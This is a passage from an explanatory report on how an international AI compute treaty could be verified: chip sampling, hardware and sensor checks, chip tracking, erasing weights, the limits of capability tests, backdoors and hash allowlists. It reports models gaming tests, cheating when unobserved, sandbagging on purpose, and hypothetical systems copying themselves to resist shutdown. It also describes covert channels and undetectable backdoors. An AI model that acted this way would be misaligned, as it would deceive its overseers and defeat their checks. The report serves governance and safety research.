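Inspectors don't have to examine every chip, because one snapshot from a forbidden run is enough to expose it. In a simple case of Shavit's formula, where inspectors want to catch a run that lasts *T* days within *T* days of its end, the number of chips to examine in each period is

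*s* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *q*(1 − e<sup>−*fT*</sup>))

Here *p* is the chance of detection the inspectors want, *q* is the share of the owner's chips the run occupies, and *f* is the average number of snapshots each chip takes per day. The term in the inner brackets is the chance that a chip in the run has taken at least one snapshot.

Suppose an owner has 100,000 H100s, the limit is 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. Shavit assumes that a violator gets the full peak speed out of each chip, because the run then needs fewer chips and is harder to catch. A run at the limit would occupy 386 chips for thirty days, or about 0.4% of the total, and each of those chips would have a 95% chance of holding a snapshot. For a 90% chance of catching the run, inspectors would have to examine about 630 chips a month, or 7,600 a year. Larger runs are much easier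 to catch. For a run of 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, Shavit's figure for the same owner is 60 chips a year.

These numbers apply to runs that reach at least twice the limit, because a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit can't show a violation. An authority could make up for this by aiming at half the limit, which would roughly double the work.

Shavit also estimates the staff needed to cover the whole world. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a limit of about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector can examine a thousand, that takes 232 people, slightly fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. A limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would require about 2,300 people, which is a much larger agency but not an impossible one.

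Monthly sampling might still find a violation too late. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could pass 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in three days, and inspectors might not reach any of its chips until weeks afterwards. By then the owner would have the weights and could have copied them. Sampling can deter an owner who fears being caught, but to stop a run before it finishes, an authority would have to approve runs in advance or watch them continuously.

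#### What the procedure still lacks

The main unsolved problem is making transcripts hard to fake. Shavit's test adapts "proof of learning", a method for showing who trained a model. Other researchers have found ways to fool the original version. A treaty violator would be harder to catch than the cheats proof of learning was meant for, because the violator knows the true history of the run and might spend more on a fake than the run cost. The inspectors' one advantage is that the owner must commit to a transcript without knowing which tests it will face. Shavit hopes this uncertainty would deter some violators even if no test is provably secure.

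AI chips also do other work, and the firmware has no simple way to detect whether it should be recording weights. Until researchers find one, Shavit would exempt some chips from logging, so the guarantee would cover only the chips that an owner submits to monitoring. Many older chips lack the necessary security features, and it may not be possible to add them.

### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification to address weaknesses of this kind, each using a separate source of evidence. If fully built, each layer could check compliance without the others, so a violator would have to defeat all six.

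| Layer | What it offers inspectors | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of the models, data and code that a chip used | Some features exist, but they are probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned networking hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Readings such as power use, to compare with the declared work | Could fit existing chips, but the analysis is unfinished |
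| Whistleblower programmes | Confidential reports from staff | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews with staff | Admissions, or accounts that contradict each other | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Evidence collected without the owner's help | Already in use for other treaties |

Chip features give the most direct view of a computation, but they require trust in the chip. In a dispute between the United States and China, the designer, the manufacturer and the owner might all answer to the same government. Security technologies of this type have also had many vulnerabilities. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

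Taps and sensors avoid this problem because they are separate devices, which both governments can inspect and which don't need to be as fast as an AI chip. But they observe the chip from outside, so their conclusions have a margin of error. Baker and colleagues consider them suitable where it doesn't matter much if a small fraction of computing goes undeclared. Under a strict limit, even a small fraction would matter a great deal, because if sensors at a site with 100,000 H100s accounted for 95% of the computing, the remaining 5% would equal the output of 5,000 chips, enough to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in six days.

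Researchers have begun testing sensors on real hardware. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current supplied to an Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, while the chip trained models, ran finished ones and did work unrelated to AI. In some of the recordings, the chip trained models during a period that the operator had declared as ordinary service, the sort of false declaration inspectors would have to catch. A treaty would need this method to work across whole data centres.

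The other three layers depend on people. Published contributor lists include 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, not counting Microsoft staff, and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out the workers who build and maintain the data centres. A government that wanted to cheat on that scale would have to trust all of these people, though it might manage with a small, carefully chosen group. Baker and colleagues also warn that these layers could become less effective as AI takes over more of the work.

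### Testing secret models in a shared data centre

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) focuses on secrecy, the obstacle that Shavit's trusted cluster was meant to remove. A government won't let a rival examine its best models, and the rival won't reveal its tests, because the owner could then prepare a model to pass them. The paper proposes combining verification hardware in each country's data centres with a neutral data centre that the governments build, guard and inspect together.

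While a model trains at the owner's site, the hardware there produces cryptographic commitments. These are short strings, similar to the hashes in Shavit's scheme, that tie the owner to particular data, code and weights without revealing them. The owner later sends the encrypted data, code and weights to the neutral data centre, where computers confirm that they match the commitments and run the rival's tests on them. The rival learns only the result, such as whether the run stayed under the limit, and the owner never sees the tests. Inspectors examine the machines at both sites beforehand and monitor them continuously.

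Harack and colleagues describe two ways to produce the commitments. One is confidential computing, a feature already built into some leading AI chips. It lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's input, and certifies that the result came from that program. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has piloted it in confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined.

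The other way is to install new devices in the network that record a commitment for everything that passes through. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a method for doing this without a processor that both sides trust. The method provides raw evidence of how the owner used a cluster, and other tools must determine whether that use was legal. It does not cover finding undeclared clusters.

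The scheme could also partly address the problem of late detection. Harack and colleagues suggest that the hardware could encrypt a finished model with two keys, one from each side. The owner could then use the model only after it had passed the tests and the rival had released its key. A forbidden run might still finish, but the violator couldn't read the resulting file. This works only if no unencrypted copy can leave the building, and the owner must accept that a rival could delay the use of an expensive model by disputing the test results.

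### What works now and what has to be built

Today's hardware supports some of these checks. Inspectors can visit buildings, read serial numbers and install cameras. Governments can set up interviews and protect whistleblowers, and owners of the newest chips can turn on confidential computing, though it may not resist a determined state. If these checks fail, the authority can have the chips switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten base much of their confidence about declared sites on this last resort, because inspectors can confirm that a chip has no power even if they can't confirm what a running chip is computing. Switching off the chips also ends all their legitimate uses.

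The complete system that would let permitted work continue doesn't exist. Harack and colleagues conclude that a treaty regulating computation in data centres would not be verifiable if governments adopted it today, but would be after five years of serious effort, though elsewhere they write "a few years". Separate devices such as network recorders might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and install, although the report leaves open how long this would take at scale. New security features inside AI chips would take several years, since manufacturers would have to design them and then replace much of the existing stock.

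Baker and colleagues give no comparable timetable. They found plausible answers to every problem they identified with the six layers, but they expect that states could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. As of early 2025, most of the specific problems they listed were receiving little or no work. The two reports agree that the task looks feasible and that most of it remains undone, but they aren't fully independent, because Miles Brundage is an author of both.

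### Searching for undeclared sites

Chip logs, network taps and sensors can't reveal a cluster that the inspectors don't know about. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies might, though Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how effective they would be. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, start from the principle that any collection of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under control, and divide the work into three sub-problems:

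- preventing escape from the control regime, which means that no monitored facility breaks the rules;
- preventing uncontrolled resource acquisition, which means that all new chips go to monitored facilities;
- detecting hidden capacity, which means finding the chips that already exist somewhere else.

A comparison of eight proposals found that most of the attention goes to monitored facilities, but judged that enforcement would break down first in the search for hidden capacity as dangerous projects get smaller. Inspectors can monitor a known chip in a cluster of any size, but smaller clusters are harder to find.

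#### Following the paperwork

One way to look for hidden chips is to work out who bought them. The research organisation Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and the other 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

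A chip's location may be unknown even when its owner is known. Epoch AI has traced only about 15% of the chips, or three million, to specific buildings. It looked only for large facilities and used only public sources, so a government with legal powers and intelligence services should do better. But smaller sites leave fewer traces of every kind, because they need fewer permits and suppliers and have fewer employees who might talk.

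#### Looking from above

A state can use satellites without anyone's permission. They are among its "national technical means", the intelligence tools it uses to check compliance with a treaty from outside. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones.

The evidence for this figure is thin. It comes from a single open analysis by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres. The program identified every data centre above 10 MW in its test and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The test included nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's true limit could lie anywhere in that gap. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one study can show that detection is possible at a certain size but can't establish the smallest size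 that anyone could detect. Intelligence agencies may have better, unpublished methods.

Cooling equipment is another reason to expect detection to get harder around this size. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling equipment that normally belongs to a much larger building, so it looks out of place. With 1,000, the equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and with 100, nothing distinctive is visible from outside.

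The number of buildings to rule out rises at the same time. One estimate puts the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A 0.1 MW site has enough power for 100 H100s, but it uses about as much as a medium-sized business, and the United States alone has millions of those. If a test wrongly flagged one building in a hundred, inspectors would have 10,000 sites to visit needlessly for every million they screened.

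These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the facility. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten think even hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out with full confidence, although one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They stress that there is little public research on this question.

### How much a small cluster can compute

The satellite figure is easier to interpret alongside the time a cluster of each size would need to exceed the proposed limits. The table uses the rate of 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second per chip.

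| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

A hundred chips together perform 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, so they need 2.5 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 290 days, to reach the strictest proposed limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A cluster a hundredth of the size that satellites reliably detect could therefore exceed that limit in less than a year. A thousand chips would take about a month.

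The looser limits are much easier to police. To pass 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a violator with 10,000 chips would have to run them for eight years, and finishing sooner would require a cluster large enough to attract attention. MIRI's draft sets its ceiling at 10<sup>24</sup> because a higher one might permit something dangerous, but this also forbids runs that are too small for anyone to find from outside. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling, lowering the ceiling to match will forbid even smaller runs, which are harder still to find.

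A developer can exceed a compute limit without building a dangerous system. Training DeepSeek-R1, which companies and individuals already use, took an estimated four times as much compute as the strictest limit allows. Someone with 100 hidden chips would need more than three years to match that, and the resulting model would be comparable to one from early 2025. For now, undetectable clusters mainly cast doubt on whether everyone is complying. They would cast doubt on whether dangerous capabilities exist only if a training run of this size became enough to produce one.

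### Tracking chips from the factory

Koopmanschap and Barten respond to the problem of small clusters. If every new chip goes straight from the factory into a monitored facility, nobody can add to a hidden cluster. The authority then has to find only the undeclared chips bought before the agreement.

Shavit describes how such tracking could work, by analogy with nuclear material accounting. Inspectors would count chips on the production line, which is feasible because, as of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make circuits fine enough for efficient AI training. The unfinished chips would then travel securely between the companies that cut and package them, and the last company to hold a missing chip would be responsible for it. When a finished chip reached its buyer, a register would link its serial number to the buyer, who would have to report any resale or damage.

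With a register, inspectors can ask an owner to produce a particular chip and no longer need to find a hidden building. Suppose all 20.2 million chips were registered and somebody diverted 100 of them. Inspectors who asked to see about 460,000 randomly chosen chips would have a 90% chance of discovering that at least one of the 100 was missing, by the sampling arithmetic used earlier for warheads in orbit. At Shavit's rate of a thousand chips per inspector each year, checking that many in a year would take 460 inspectors. That is a large staff, but searching millions of ordinary buildings would be harder.

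The records would have to be very accurate for this to work. If honest owners lost or scrapped one chip in ten thousand without reporting it, the same sample would turn up about 46 chips missing for innocent reasons, and inspectors would have to check whether each one was in a hidden cluster.

Some tools for locating chips are already in use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates two methods as relatively established: remote video inspections of data centres and live video tours in which an auditor directs the camera. It treats audits of the capacity that cloud companies provide to customers as novel. The paper suggests using export controls as a trial for these methods, since a government that enforces them must also confirm where chips went. An AI agreement could later adopt whichever methods worked.

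Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking would remain effective even if smaller clusters became dangerous, and that a secret factory for frontier AI chips is not currently feasible. But their analysis leaves out consumer graphics chips, and Harack and colleagues warn that the most powerful of these are nearly as capable as specialised ones. If violators could train on them, the register would have to cover products that millions of people own, or manufacturers would have to limit what the chips can do.

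Tracking also does nothing about chips that are already hidden. Shavit expects older chips to matter less over time as newer ones outperform them. That would help with a rule about the frontier, because a project using old chips would fall further behind, but not with a fixed ceiling such as 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, because a working H100 stays as fast as it was when new. Old chips would also lose their value more slowly if an agreement stopped progress at the frontier.

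Inspectors would therefore have to find the existing stock soon after an agreement took effect, because 100 missed chips could be enough to exceed the strictest ceiling within the first year. The task also grows while governments negotiate. Baker and colleagues cite estimates that Nvidia shipped about half a million H100s in 2023 and was expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million in 2024. Inspectors will have to use satellites, sales records and informants to find any that their owners fail to declare.

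## Whether anyone can confirm that a dangerous algorithm is gone

Inspectors who found every undeclared chip would still have to account for the files those chips had produced. Suppose a state admits that it trained a forbidden model and agrees to give it up. Even if inspectors watch it delete the weights, they need to know that no other copy exists. If the state instead keeps the model and claims to have removed the dangerous capability, inspectors have to check that the model can't do what the agreement forbids. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, can seem to show that this second check is impossible in principle.

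### Proofs of erasure

Cryptographers have a way for a device to prove that it has overwritten its own memory. Perito and Tsudik (2010), in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, designed it for cheap equipment such as wireless sensors, which an operator may want to clear of malware from a distance. An infected sensor might falsely report that it had erased everything, so the method relies on the fact that a full memory has no room for anything else:

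1. The verifier, for example a laptop, sends the device a string of random bits as long as the device's writable memory.
2. The device stores the string, which overwrites its old contents.
3. The device sends the string back, and the verifier checks that it matches.

Random data can't be compressed, so a device that had kept some of its old contents would have no room for the whole random string. In a faster version of the test, the device returns only a short code calculated from the string, using the last bits as a key. Because the key arrives last, the device can't start the calculation early and discard the data as it comes in. On a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, sending the random data took about a minute and calculating the code took between 28 and 95 seconds.

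The verifier can save more time by asking about a random sample of memory blocks. An owner who hid a one-terabyte model on a ten-terabyte drive would leave a tenth of the blocks without the required random data, and would have about a 0.003% chance (0.9<sup>100</sup>) of passing a check of 100 blocks. Filling the drive with random data over a link of 10 gigabits a second would take a little over two hours.

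Researchers have tested these methods only on much smaller devices. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) compares seven protocols on three devices, the largest with 440 kilobytes of memory. In some designs, the device generates the filler itself from a short seed, so the verifier has less to send. One of these designs can guarantee the erasure of only 1/32 of the memory. In another, the work grows with the square of the memory size, so a terabyte would require about five trillion times as much work as 440 kilobytes.

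Size matters less than the owner's control over the hardware. Perito and Tsudik assume that the device has a fixed amount of memory and that nobody has modified it, and they note that software checks can't work in general against someone who modifies the hardware. Malware can't add memory to a sensor, but a state could declare a ten-terabyte drive that actually held twenty, fill half of it with random data and keep the weights on the other half.

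The method also assumes that the device gets no outside help. A connected device could forward the random data to an accomplice, let it work out the answer and keep its old contents. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by timing the replies. The device has to answer a series of questions too quickly for a distant accomplice to supply the answers, and the paper proves three such protocols secure. In a data centre, though, the accomplice might be a machine in the next rack, so inspectors would still need to disconnect the device.

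Overwriting is also weaker than permanent destruction, which has to withstand forensic recovery. An inspector removing forbidden weights would need permanent destruction, although Gil-Pons and colleagues point out that someone removing malware does not. Inspectors could avoid all these difficulties by crushing the drives, but they would then be sure only about those drives.

### Copies that inspectors don't know about

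A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers in its weights) takes up one terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte. That fits on a pocket-sized drive. A connection of one gigabit a second could copy it in a little over two hours, and storing each parameter in half a byte would halve both the size and the time.

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, says that the weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte and that verifiable deletion is an unsolved problem. Ordinary training spreads copies of a model over many chips, and developers save many checkpoints along the way. Even with tamper-proof logs, someone might reconstruct the weights from physical signals the hardware gives off, such as its power use, and the developer could do this much more easily than an outside thief. A state that had deleted every copy couldn't prove it to its rivals, much as Iraq struggled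 to document weapons it had destroyed.

A leftover copy would also be easy to use. According to Barnett, a model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold a trillion-parameter model that takes up one terabyte. The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 such chips unmonitored, so one of these clusters could hold the whole model.

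An authority has a better chance if it controls the copies from the start. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that the most promising way to monitor every use of a particular model is to keep its weights at a few monitored locations, secured even against the developer. The two-key encryption that Harack and colleagues suggest would serve the same purpose. Both measures have to be in place before training begins. For a dangerous model that already exists, Barnett recommends at least monitoring what the developer runs and watching for attempts to move the weights, but warns that copies may have left before the surveillance started.

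### Weights that anyone can download

If a developer had published the model's weights, as many do, the authority would have to find everyone who downloaded them. Barnett classifies the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. If the developer had shared the weights with only a small group, police might stop the weights from spreading further, but they could hardly verify that nobody in the group had made another copy.

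In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson estimated for Epoch AI that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's index of general capability, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If the same delay applied to the hacking skills that OpenAI reported in Astra on 1 September, an open model would match them around the start of 2027. An average over many tests can't predict when one skill will spread, and open models may do better on public tests than in other work. Still, the estimate suggests that an authority might have only months before a new capability appears in an open model, unless it also stops the open developers.

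Future models might even spread without human help. Barnett discusses systems that could acquire computing power, copy their own weights to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut them down. He cites a RAND report that explores countermeasures as extreme as shutting down the internet or setting off high-altitude electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics. Even these might fail, since some data centres have shielding.

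### Why a failed test proves little

A state might instead keep its model and invite inspectors to confirm that it is harmless. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains why tests can't confirm this. A model that completes a task has the ability to do it, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or need instructions, tools or further training that the testers didn't find. Tests can therefore set a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound.

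In a security test called CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work. With it, the model exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. An inspector who had relied on the first result would have approved a model that needed only better scaffolding to become good at hacking.

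Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle rule out misuse by people if the testers are better than any attacker at drawing out dangerous abilities, for example because they have a version of the model without safety training. The testers lose that advantage if the weights leak, because attackers can then make the same modifications and experiment for as long as they like. The advantage also gives little reassurance about a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester had found.

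Even when the results are clear, someone has to decide how much ability is too much. Anthropic concluded in November that its model Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's second threshold for biological risk. In one exercise, expert teams wrote research reports with the model's help. Graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but they estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. The commentator Zvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic's decision but wants the company to say what result would have changed it. Rival governments would need to agree on that before either tested the other's model.

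### Models that recognise tests

A test is less reliable if the model can tell it is being tested. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI has found that each generation of its models is better at this, because stronger models more easily notice synthetic data and inconsistencies in simulated tools. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found the same ability in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. American and Chinese inspectors would therefore both face this problem.

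Recognising a test can make a model behave better than usual. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment that gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after the experimenter added a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

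Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found a difference in the opposite direction, in a study that Infobae describes. They compared how well six OpenAI models respected warnings in a safety test and in roughly similar cases of real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, even though they mentioned being tested far more often there. Their success depended on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3% of the attempts in which they identified its purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% of those in which they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions. Inspectors therefore can't correct for test recognition by adjusting every score in the same direction.

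These experiments measure how models behave, but an inspector looking for a forbidden capability wants to know what they can do. A model could hide a capability by sandbagging, which means deliberately performing worse than it can. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex has occasionally done this without being told to, for instance on biology questions. Barnett and Thiergart discuss countering sandbagging by training the model further on the task until its full ability shows. That may work where people can supply good examples, such as known software flaws, but nobody can write examples of a kind of attack that the model has discovered and no human knows.

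#### What interpretability adds

Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model, provides a partial check on these effects. When Anthropic (2026) assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February, researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test, which Anthropic calls evaluation awareness, and repeated their audits. Some misaligned behaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, became modestly more common, while results on other tests changed little (quoted in Zvi, *Claude Opus 4.6*). The original audits may therefore have made the model look slightly safer than it was. But the model may also rely on these signals to recognise misuse in ordinary use, in which case suppressing them would have removed a working safeguard.

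Anthropic has since used such tools to review audit transcripts one by one. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The post criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

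Inspectors can use interpretability methods to expose a misleading test, but not yet to certify that a capability is absent. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, judge that these methods are not mature enough to produce conclusive evidence that all experts would accept. They describe the firmer evidence available under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, when inspectors measured the neutrons given off by warheads to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Both governments could check such a measurement against an objective standard.

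### Hidden behaviour that no feasible test can find

A dishonest developer could make the inspector's task even harder. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when an input contains a secret signal. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, finding the backdoor by querying the model would take an impractical amount of computation. For certain simple types of model, even full access to the weights and training data wouldn't make the search practical.

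A state could use such a backdoor to hide a forbidden ability during inspection and restore it later with the secret signal, so an inspector who distrusts the developer can't treat even very thorough testing as proof that the ability is absent. The proofs show that such backdoors are possible, not that any particular model has one, and the result about full access doesn't cover today's large language models. A backdoor also wouldn't give a model an ability that its training couldn't produce.

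### What Rice's theorem does and doesn't forbid

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns what programs do, not how they are written. Suppose at least one program computes a function with a given property and at least one computes a function without it. The functions may give no output for some inputs. Then no procedure can take an arbitrary program and always determine correctly, in a finite number of steps, whether the function it computes has that property.

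The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program stops. Suppose a perfect checker for some property existed. Assume that a program that never produces any output lacks the property (if it has the property, use the opposite property instead), and let *G* be a program that has the property. To find out whether a program *M* stops on an input *x*, write a new program that first runs *M* on *x*, ignores the result, and then behaves exactly like *G*. If *M* stops, the new program has the property. If *M* never stops, the new program never produces output, so it lacks the property. The checker could therefore be used to determine whether any program stops on any input, which Turing proved impossible.

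The ability to produce a working cyberattack looks like a property of this kind, if someone can define it precisely. The theorem only rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for every possible program. It leaves open whether someone can verify that a particular AI system is safe.

A typical language model accepts inputs up to a fixed length and performs a limited number of operations to produce each token, a word or part of a word. If an inspector also limits the length of the output and fixes any random choices, the model has finitely many possible inputs and always stops, so the inspector could in principle test every input. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>5000</sup> inputs of 1,000 tokens, far too many to test in practice. Rice's theorem doesn't address how much computation a check requires, and cleverer methods might require less. Connecting the model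 to tools and extra memory makes the analysis harder, but an inspector can still ask what the whole system could do within a fixed number of steps.

The inspector can also refuse to approve anything uncertain. A checker that is allowed to reject harmless programs only needs to be right about the programs it approves. Compilers for many programming languages already reject some correct programs because they can't confirm that the programs are free of certain errors. Under an arms agreement, this caution would mean that some harmless models stay switched off.

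### Running only approved models

An allowlist would put this reply into practice. The authority would keep a list of approved models' hashes, and monitored data centres could run only files whose hashes match. Barnett mentions such a system as a way to contain dangerous models that already exist. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this check, because comparing hashes identifies the file on a machine without determining what it can do.

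Inspectors would also have to confirm that the machine ran the approved file. They could record its inputs and outputs and recompute a sample, much as Shavit proposes for training runs. Here too, two honest runs can differ slightly, in this case because of rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) warns that an owner could use these differences to smuggle out information or hide extra computation. Statistical checks can limit the leak but can't stop it completely.

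Limiting how much data a hidden channel can carry may still be valuable. If a data centre produces 100 billion tokens a day, a channel carrying one bit per token could move a one-terabyte model out of the building in 80 days, while one carrying a hundredth of a bit per token would need about 22 years. A check that requires the recomputed output to match the original bit for bit would leave no rounding differences to exploit.

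Choosing the models for the list is harder than enforcing it, because the authority must again rely on tests that give only a lower bound on a model's capabilities. It could be cautious and list only models that took little computation to train, or older models that millions of people have used without discovering the forbidden capability. Either kind of model could still turn out to have the capability, so the authority would need the power to remove models from the list, though removal would not recall copies elsewhere.

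Approving a file also doesn't settle how people may use it. GPT-4 Turbo's weights were the same before and after Project Naptime improved its results, so their hash would have matched both times. The list would also need to cover the surrounding software. Further training changes the weights and so the hash, which means every hospital or company that adapted an approved model would need a new approval. A model approved with a planted backdoor would pass every hash check. To guard against this, the authority could refuse models from developers it distrusts, or list only models whose training it had supervised from the start.

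The list only works on machines that enforce it. A stolen or downloaded copy could still run on an unmonitored 16-chip cluster. To prevent this, the authority would have to move even small clusters into monitored facilities. Barnett thinks this may be prohibitively difficult, and that never training the dangerous model would be far easier.

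## How the cost of rebuilding falls, and whether research bans slow it

If an authority destroys every copy of a dangerous model, a violator has to train it again, which takes skilled people and computing power. Rebuilding will take longer as the years pass if people lose the skill through lack of practice, but it will take less time if the amount of computation needed keeps falling.

### Whether people can forget a technology

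MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that humanity could, in a qualified sense, uninvent nuclear weapons. Their argument depends on tacit knowledge, which is skill that nobody has fully put into words and that people pass on by working together. Diagrams and textbooks can outlast the people who wrote them, but tacit knowledge is lost if no new generation practises it. They suggest that if nobody designed or made bombs for perhaps two generations, anyone who then wanted one might have to reinvent much of the skill, even with the old documents in hand.

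A longer version in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) begins with Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. In 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems of the design. The physicist Eugene Wigner told a colleague that assembling a bomb would be easy once there was enough plutonium. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Many worked on practical problems the physicists had underestimated, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles and detonating them at every point almost simultaneously.

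The study also drew on interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. The designers said that even their best computer models left out important physics, so they relied on judgement built up over years of comparing predictions with tests. They said a newcomer with a background in the relevant physics took five years to become useful. One designer had tried and failed to write this judgement down in a classified textbook.

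States that received a working design still found it hard to copy. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the Soviet team took four years to build its version, slightly longer than the original project. Britain, which employed people who had worked at Los Alamos, needed five years. According to American officials, China gave Pakistan a proven design, which Pakistani engineers then spent several years learning to build.

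Some of this evidence has other explanations. These countries also had to produce their own plutonium or uranium, so the totals don't show how long the design work took. Many of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a motive to stress what documents leave out. But MacKenzie and Spinardi report that colleagues who favoured the ban also thought tacit knowledge mattered. Every new nuclear state also seems to have succeeded with its first test, which is surprising if the skill is so hard to recreate.

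A more direct challenge came from the Nth Country Experiment at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory. Livermore recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about the inner workings of nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. They produced a design, as the title of Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* indicates. But designing a bomb on paper doesn't require the casting, machining and assembly that gave the Soviet and British teams trouble.

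MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that uninvention would be incomplete. People would still know that a bomb is possible, which makes it easier to persist after failures. The nuclear power industry and makers of armour-piercing weapons would preserve related skills, and a crude bomb might need much less skill than the ones in today's arsenals. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, because it slows a state that wants to rebuild. After a long enough gap, the delay might let intelligence agencies discover the project before it succeeds. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of skill as one part of a larger task, since a state would also have to dismantle the materials and institutions around its weapons and change what the weapons mean to it.

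### Why AI skills are harder to lose

AI developers also depend on tacit knowledge. Scher cites industry engineers who report that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones. Guessing which ideas will work at scale takes experience, and a research group that disbanded would lose some of it.

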